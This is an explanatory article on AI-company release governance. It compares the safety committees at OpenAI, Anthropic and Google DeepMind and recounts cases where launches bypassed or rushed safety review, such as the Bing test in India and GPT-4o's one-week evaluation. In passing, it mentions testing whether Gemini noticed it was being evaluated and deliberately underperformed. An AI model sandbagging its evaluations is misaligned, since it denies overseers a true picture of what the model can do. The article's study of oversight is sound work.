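# Safety committees, product launches and dissent inside AI companies

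## Who decides whether an AI model is released?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before selling access to them, and the leading companies have each put someone in charge of judging the results. A safety committee here means any group inside a company that reviews the risks of a model or feature before release, whether it can block the release or only advise. The product team is the staff and executives responsible for building and launching the product on schedule. The two groups often want different things, because another month of testing may reveal an unnoticed flaw but also gives competitors another month to work.

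Most of the formal rules are in a company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a staff group advises and a board committee oversees. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a named officer decides together with the chief executive. Google DeepMind, the Google AI lab that develops Gemini, sends its models to a review council. In the GPT-4 period, OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, and some of that board's cases are still disputed.

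Accounts of who decides go out of date quickly because companies often revise their rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions that took effect between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI's current rules date from April 2025, but the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting them (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

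### From finished training to release

A company's staff use a new model before its customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, when staff keep it in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment); internal deployment, when they test its alignment and monitor it closely; and external deployment. The company may already depend on the model before anyone asks whether to release it to the public.

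At OpenAI, that decision starts with automated tests, which use tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability such as breaking into a computer network. If the scores suggest that the model is near a preset threshold, specialists investigate further, sometimes with outside experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European law, treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

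Reports conflict over who runs these tests at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides accept that senior staff are now responsible for the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether a team still coordinates their work. The answer matters because a committee can only judge the evidence that testers bring to it.

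The committee receives a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections around it and how well they work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open a qualitatively new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during its development. Neither rating forbids a release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model to get that rating. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the designation required stronger safeguards.

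The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI safety staff, then reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a different kind of release. Under the framework, its members should try to keep any further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This instruction is reasonable in a company that has to release products, but it means the reviewers have to consider some of the product team's concerns during the review.

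The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of deployment decisions, and under that framework the same executive makes the final decision on what is acceptable.

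The board has authority over the executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. The advisory group has no stated right of appeal to the board if the chief executive rejects its advice. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through a separate channel, but it is not a breach for an executive to hear the group's advice and decline to follow it.

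Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a system card, with much of the same kind of content, for each new model it releases. If a new public model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed, the company must publish a new analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. In-house experts draft the Risk Report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. Ordinarily, the two executives make this decision first and then send it, with the report and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

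The exception is a decision that relies on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own model adds little danger because other companies' models pose the danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts this as an additional oversight commitment. Under a comparable clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protection, provided that it confirms the facts rigorously, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. The clause does not require the board's consent. Anthropic's requirement for extra approval is sensible because marginal risk is the reasoning that a company under competitive pressure will find easiest to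 accept.

At Google DeepMind, the process centres on a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Under the procedure Google DeepMind (2025) described, a corporate governance body reviews the case before general release. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) identifies the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Products built on a model go through other reviews, so a new Gemini model and an app that uses it are approved separately. The company also publishes its findings, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on misuse, testing by independent outsiders, and whether the model noticed it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed.

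Google was also due to move about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, from DeepMind to its public policy and government relations unit in September 2026, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. The assessors would then answer to managers responsible for the company's standing with officials instead of to the people who build the model. It is hard to tell from the reorganisation alone whether their independence from the developers would matter more than their new managers' interest in government relations.

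### Four forms of safety committee

These bodies differ in whether they can block a release, whom they report to, who appoints and removes their members, and who can overrule them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the weakest of them on paper. The leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI says the rotation is meant to combine experience with fresh perspectives. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that a spokesperson repeated this reason in 2025, when the company brought all its safety governance under the group and the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. But a member who opposes a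 launch may need the leadership's goodwill a few months later to be reappointed. The group does have one source of influence beyond its formal powers, which is that OpenAI must document its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. If an executive overrules the group, colleagues can therefore read a record of it.

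OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee draws its authority from the board. When the company created it in May 2024, its leaders included chief executive Sam Altman and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. This arrangement was flawed because Altman was helping to oversee decisions for which he was responsible. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, with authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

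On paper, the committee can stop a release, but the way it gets information weakens that power. The *Preparedness Framework* gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports from the leadership, so much of what it learns about a disputed launch comes from the people who want to launch. Directors also work part time, while product schedules change from week to week. The committee can therefore intervene when somebody alerts it, but is less able to notice a problem on its own.

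Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one member of staff who approves relevant training and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees the policy's resources and interprets its wording. The officer and the chief executive make the final determination jointly, so the officer's refusal ought to be enough to hold up a release. But the procedure has no rule for a disagreement between them, and the governance section does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. Both gaps affect whether the officer could resist a determined chief executive.

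Anthropic has added checks on this pair. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, version history). At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. But the outside reviewers may receive it up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to respond, so their comments can arrive after the decision. Anthropic says only that it will try to move the review earlier.

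Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has the most straightforward power of the four because it approves model releases. Much less is public about who sits on it. Google says a second body, the AGI Futures Council, complements the launch reviews. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person at most kinds of work.) Google DeepMind added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called that section "thin" and found that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

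| Body | Can it block a release? | Whom does it report to? | Who appoints and removes its members? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI staff) | No, it recommends | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the result |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI board) | Yes, it can delay a launch | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The board | Presumably the full board |
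| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Apparently, since approval is joint with the chief executive | No superior named; sends decisions to the board and the Trust | Not stated in the policy | No procedure stated; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk is central |
| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | Yes, it approves model releases | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

These powers matter more as test results become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When results are ambiguous, the outcome depends on who has the authority to interpret them, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive is one of those people.

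In November 2026 OpenAI started a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conversations with employees, the resolution of disputes and the publication of findings. Such assessors may give a committee evidence that did not pass through the company's managers.

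### Disagreement, dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

Committees are only one way to raise an objection. Suppose a company's testers have found a weakness in a new model, the safety committee has recommended two more weeks of work, and the chief executive has approved a launch for Tuesday anyway.

Ordinary disagreement is part of the job. For example, two testers may disagree about whether a score is close enough to the threshold to worry about, so they run the test again. Internal dissent is disagreement with a decision, expressed to people inside the organisation. One of the testers might write to the chief executive arguing that a Tuesday release is too early. The tester accepts that the decision belongs to someone else but tries to change it.

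Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organisation discloses conduct or danger there to someone able to act on it. The tester would be blowing the whistle by telling a regulator that the company is about to launch without safeguards that its own framework requires. Dissent and whistleblowing overlap because the recipient can also be inside the company, such as a director who is told facts that management has withheld from the board.

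Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission. An employee who sends a journalist the launch date has leaked but not blown the whistle, because the date reveals neither misconduct nor danger. Sending the suppressed test results may be both leaking and whistleblowing, if publication is likely to make somebody act. The company and the employee often disagree about the label, with the company calling the disclosure a leak and the employee calling it a warning.

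Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern, by dismissal, demotion, exclusion or legal threat. The tester's manager retaliates if they drop the tester from the next model's evaluation because of the letter, even if the tester keeps the same salary and title. Retaliation can be hard to prove because managers also reassign people for ordinary reasons.

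## How do launches get past a safety review?

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its former executives and directors testify under oath. Most of these cases concern the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Journalists have described other cases at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman suggested that he and Elon Musk become the first members of a Safety Board, which he called the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". The email is one of the court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

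The Deployment Safety Board was a later way of requiring a second approval before launch. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. The review was to come before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in her deposition that the review methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

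### The trial of Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later left. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, a reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

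The jury trial began in late April 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California. The safety reviews came up because they were relevant to whether OpenAI had kept to its mission and whether people could believe Altman, but none of the claims depended on whether a particular model had gone through a particular review. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination by citing the testimony of Toner and two other former colleagues, chief technology officer Mira Murati and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

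Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman because he sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours before finding that he had missed the legal deadline, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That finding does not settle whether Altman misled anyone about a safety review, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite the verdict as evidence of whether the testimony was true.

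The testimony is still better evidence than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper. The witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. But Musk's lawyers had chosen the topics, and Musk owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a rival. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had quit after his co-founders refused to give him control of the organisation or let Tesla absorb it.

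Some witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever has a new AI company too, but he testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that OpenAI had to take its safety rules seriously. He was a paid expert witness for Musk's team.

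A witness's concessions can help in judging the rest of their testimony. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, agreed under cross-examination that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Murati criticised the directors for dismissing Altman in November 2023 and said the decision had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Neither statement helped Musk, so it is hard to dismiss the two women as his partisans. It matters more, though, whether a witness saw or heard the event, and the OpenAI cases differ a good deal in this respect.

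### The Bing test in India

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. On 7 May 2026, Campbell told the court about the test, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts it among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Altman had not told the directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

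The public first heard of the test in June 2024, two years before the trial, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft at first told the newspaper that its tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that small Bing tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed them beforehand. Because Microsoft had no reason to admit this unless it was true, the Indian test is the most firmly established of the OpenAI cases.

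Microsoft could bypass the review because it had both the model and the search engine. A joint committee can require its approval before a launch, but a partner that already has a working copy of the model can start without it, and the committee may find out only afterwards. OpenAI could have prevented this by withholding the model until the review was complete, at some disadvantage to a partner that was also its largest investor.

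The two sides may also have had different ideas of what counted as a release. A product team can see a trial on a small share of users as a precaution, because it exposes problems before they reach many people. Microsoft listed incremental release among the steps it had taken to manage the risks of Bing Chat, its GPT-4 chatbot. A safety committee would see the same trial as a deployment, because the public is using a model that nobody has cleared. Microsoft's 2023 description of the board supports the committee's view, because people typing queries into Bing were using a downstream product. Microsoft also wrote in that document that the board had reviewed GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the review came after the Indian test.

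Campbell said that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". There is a fair argument for exempting small, low-risk trials from review, but the committee should decide on any exemption before the trial starts, because a product team that decides for itself which tests are too small to review will eventually misjudge one.

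### Three GPT-4 features

According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had approved only one. In the Indian case, nobody claimed that the safety board had given its approval.

Hagey relied on insiders, and the discrepancy has several possible explanations. Altman may have lied, misremembered, repeated what somebody else had told him, or treated a favourable discussion as a decision. Whatever the explanation, directors who accepted his word would have believed that two features had passed a review when they had not.

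Around the same time, Altman also did not tell the directors about the decision to go ahead with a much larger launch, the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. TechCrunch reported this in its account of the testimony of Tasha McCauley, another former director, who told the court that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" that what they heard from management allowed them to make informed decisions.

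Toner's request worked, but it depended on a part-time director suspecting that an oral assurance might be wrong. OpenAI could remove the need for this by having the safety committee send its decisions directly to the directors, with a copy to the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee's current right to demand reports helps only if a director already doubts a summary.

### The claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

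In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board, so the attempt to skip the review, if it was one, failed.

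Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about a 52-page memo on Altman that he had sent to the company's independent directors in 2023. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", the initials of the Deployment Safety Board. The lawyer called that episode "the Turbo matter" and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. The people and the disputed legal opinion also match Murati's story.

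Sutskever could not tell the lawyer whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. The screenshots in that section had all come from Murati, and he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

Sutskever's memo therefore does not independently confirm the conversation between Altman and Murati, but its date is useful. Murati was evidently giving much the same account in 2023, before Musk sued and before she had a rival company, so she cannot have invented it for the trial. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also quotes her broader testimony. When asked whether she had found Altman candid with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati answered "Not always".

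None of this shows what Altman believed when he spoke to Murati. He might have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, or Kwon might have given Altman and Murati slightly different answers. Murati described "misalignment" between the two men's statements and called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Her testimony is strong evidence that Altman told her something Kwon did not support, but weaker evidence that he knew it was false. Kwon is best placed to say what the legal advice was.

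Claiming that a model is exempt from review can work better than pressuring the reviewers, because they may never learn that there was a model to review. Murati could check the claim with one conversation because she was chief technology officer and knew whom to ask. An engineer several levels down who heard that the lawyers had cleared a launch would probably have gone ahead with it. If only the safety committee could grant exemptions, and had to do so in writing, the engineer could ask to see the written exemption.

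### A week to test GPT-4o

By the spring of 2024 OpenAI had a new set of rules, its preparedness framework, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply them. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet that date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The evaluations took one week, despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

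Other sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had slightly longer, nine days. They may have started counting from a different point, and the difference hardly affects the argument.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion. A representative of its preparedness team, speaking anonymously, agreed that the evaluations had taken place in one week and that the schedule had been "squeezed", but maintained that the team had enough time to complete them. The team had expected the problem, and in April the representative had gone to the company's leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the evaluations and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

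The fallback plan weakens the complaint about the party, because OpenAI could reasonably plan to celebrate on a fixed date if it had a tested model to release then whatever the results. The company also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features for further safety work. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

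But the plan would have helped only if a week of testing was long enough to find the problem. Testers in a hurry are far more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that isn't there. The preparedness team also warned the reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, that they would have limited time to analyse the results. Reviewers who are short of time can spot a glaring failure, but they have little chance to ask for another experiment when a score is ambiguous.

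Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the Post's account claimed the tests had missed a particular danger. The employees objected that OpenAI had treated a new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered. The preparedness representative partly agreed, saying the team had told itself "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

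In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, before its planned release. People familiar with the testing of GPT-4 told the newspaper that evaluators had six months to test that model, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

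Automation answers part of the criticism. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Automation is a weaker answer to the story about GPT-4, where people found some of the dangers only after long use, because a standard set of questions covers the dangers its designers already had in mind. For each model, OpenAI could publish how often testers were still finding new problems when the test period ended, which would be a better measure than the length of the period.

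### Google's edited risk assessment

In early 2023, Google was hurrying to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard. Reviewers in its Responsible Innovation group, which assessed products against Google's AI principles, judged that Bard was not ready and recommended against releasing it. Jen Gennai, who led the group, then changed their document. Two people with knowledge of the process told the New York Times in April 2023 that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to a limited number of users in March 2023.

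Gennai gave the newspaper a different account of the editing, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks and harms to the document. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She also told Bloomberg that she had not made the decision alone, but had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further safeguards and disclaimers. Google said the internal debates were part of the reason for releasing Bard as an experiment.

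In both accounts, Gennai revised her reviewers' work, and they could both be accurate about the content. A revised document can list more risks and still worry readers less, particularly if it no longer includes the advice to stop. Only comparing the two drafts would show whether her changes softened the assessment overall.

Gennai's argument about the reviewers' role is less convincing. If calling a launch an "experiment" takes away the reviewers' say over whether to proceed, a product team has a strong incentive to call it one. Bard was also open to members of the public, much as Bing had been in India. The senior leaders were entitled to reject the reviewers' advice, but they would have been better informed if they had seen it. Google could have kept the original recommendation in the file and attached Gennai's objections.

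### Automated reviews at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed who carries out the review. For years, its product teams had needed approval from human risk assessors before releasing an update. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, which would identify the risks and set requirements. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met them.

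These reviews covered all kinds of product changes, many unrelated to frontier models. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine novel and complex issues. There is a good case for this, since assessors with thousands of trivial updates to review have less attention for the few that matter, and an automated system applies the same rules every time. But NPR also found that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, which do not sound like routine work.

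The questionnaire is the weak point because the AI system assesses a project from its developers' description, and developers who have not noticed a danger will not mention it. A human assessor can ask about something missing from the form. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that their employer does not mainly judge them on privacy, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking.

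Under Meta's plan, a product team could still ask for a human review, and projects with new kinds of risk were supposed to get one. The team's own answers would largely determine whether a project's risks counted as new. Meta could check how well this sorting works by sending a random sample of automatically approved projects to human assessors and counting how many they would have stopped. That would require keeping enough assessors, but in October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was telling some employees in its risk organisation that automation was replacing their roles.

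## Why is the head of safety in a weaker position than the executive who wants to launch?

A head of safety can be right about a danger and still lose the argument, because the executive who wants to launch usually controls the budget and the schedule, and often makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders chose the date by which GPT-4o's testers had to finish, and Google's leaders decided how much weight to give the advice on Bard. Neither company had to break a rule to launch. An executive doesn't have to be reckless to want to launch, since it can be the profitable choice even when everyone agrees on the size of the risk.

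### The arithmetic of a month's delay

Suppose a company has finished a model and its head of safety asks for another month of testing. The month would cost the company $200 million in lost sales and remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm. The company would bear 20 per cent of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. These numbers are invented.

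A 1 per cent chance of $50 billion in harm is an expected harm of $500 million, and the company's share of that is $100 million.

| Effect of the delay (invented figures) | For the company | For society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $100 million | $500 million |
| Lost sales | $200 million | $200 million |
| Balance | $100 million worse off | $300 million better off |

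The company expects to save $100 million by launching now, so it launches. Delaying would have prevented $500 million in harm to society, for a net gain of $300 million after subtracting the company's lost sales. The $300 million is a rough figure, because some of those sales would go to competitors and so not be lost to society, while customers would lose a month's use of the product.

With the same costs, society benefits from the delay whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.4 per cent, but the company benefits only when it is above 2 per cent. Between those two points, an executive who cares only about the company's profits will launch even though a delay would be better for society, and a more accurate risk estimate from the head of safety won't change that. But if the company had to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm, it would delay even at a 1 per cent risk.

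Real executives also care about their reputations and about not hurting people. Nobody knows the true probability of an accident to within a percentage point, and that uncertainty tends to weaken the head of safety's position, partly because of the budget.

### Computing power

Safety researchers need the same scarce chips that the company uses to train its next model and serve its customers, so whoever allocates the chips influences how well the safety staff can measure a risk. A team with too few chips might report only that the chance of an accident is between 0.1 and 3 per cent. That range includes both break-even points in the invented example, so the finding would not settle anything.

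The best-known dispute over chips concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. The team lasted ten months. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* says that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

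Fortune's sources were anonymous, and the promise was vague enough for OpenAI to argue that it had meant to use most of the computing power in the later years. But an even pace would have been about 5 per cent a year, and the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is well short of that too, assuming it measures the same thing as the promise. Leike also confirmed the shortage under his own name, though he gave no percentage. In his resignation thread, which Lawfare quotes, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute".

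OpenAI's promise of chips for the team had no published timetable, and nobody outside the company could check whether it was kept. Two of OpenAI's most senior researchers led the team and still could not get the chips, so a less prominent head of safety would presumably have done worse. A yearly minimum, with the amount actually provided reported to the board, would have given Leike something to enforce.

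In August 2026 OpenAI gave a similar figure for a different kind of safety work, putting the computing cost of its new safety monitoring at 20 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitoring has to run whenever the models do, this spending will be harder to postpone than a research budget, because a product team could not launch without the monitoring.

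### The calendar

The executive who sets a launch date also sets the length of the safety tests, because testers get whatever time remains once the model is ready. If training finishes two weeks late and the date stays the same, the testers lose two weeks without the executive having to ask anyone for less testing. The head of safety has to ask for a delay to get that time back, and so becomes the person holding up the product.

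At least one former employee thought the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o was typical. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before GPT-4o launched, said in an interview quoted by the Sun Journal that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

The pressure has probably grown since then. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, research chief Mark Chen said that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". Chen also told Wired, in remarks repeated by Gizmodo, that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". An executive has little reason to exaggerate that problem. A company could ease the pressure by setting a minimum testing period that starts when testers receive the final model,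 so that any delay in finishing the model would also delay the launch.

### The burden of proof

Safety tests often end without a clear answer, so the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. An ambiguous score leads to a launch if the head of safety must show that the model is dangerous, but to more testing if the executive must show that it is safe.

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of putting the burden of proof on the safety side. He was responding to a post about OpenAI's approach to safety, which he argued tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post did not state such a rule. It described development as a continuous series of systems, each of which teaches the company how to make the next one safe. It linked OpenAI's old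 view of AGI as a sudden leap to treating the systems of the day with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" (quoted in thezvi, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). Its example was GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. Brundage's reading is a reasonable inference, because a company that worries about disproportionate caution will want strong evidence before it delays a release.

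In one case, OpenAI has also put the burden of proof on those who want to launch. In August 2026 it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. It probably helped that the company had written the threshold before anyone knew which product it would delay, since it is easier to agree on a standard of proof when no particular launch depends on it.

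### Visible delays and invisible accidents

The sales lost to a delay show up in the company's accounts within months, but there is no record of an accident that the delay prevented. Suppose the invented company faced the same choice before 100 launches and always waited the extra month. It would lose $20 billion in sales and, on average, prevent one accident costing $50 billion. Nobody could tell which delay had prevented an accident, so to a finance director, the head of safety would seem to have lost the company $20 billion for no benefit.

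The executive's results are easier to see than the head of safety's. A successful launch brings in customers straight away. If an accident follows a year later, responsibility may be spread across everyone who approved the release, and the executive may have moved to another job. Companies could partly correct this imbalance by recording near misses, the dangerous faults that testers found and the company fixed before release. A list of ten serious faults caught in a year would give a head of safety some results to show in budget discussions.

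### Rivals' launches

A competitor's launch makes waiting more expensive, because customers can go elsewhere, and it makes the marginal-risk argument more persuasive. If a rival's equally dangerous model would cause the same accident half the time, the delay in the example prevents $250 million of expected harm instead of $500 million, and the benefit to society after lost sales falls from $300 million to $50 million. If the rival's executives make the same calculation, both companies launch.

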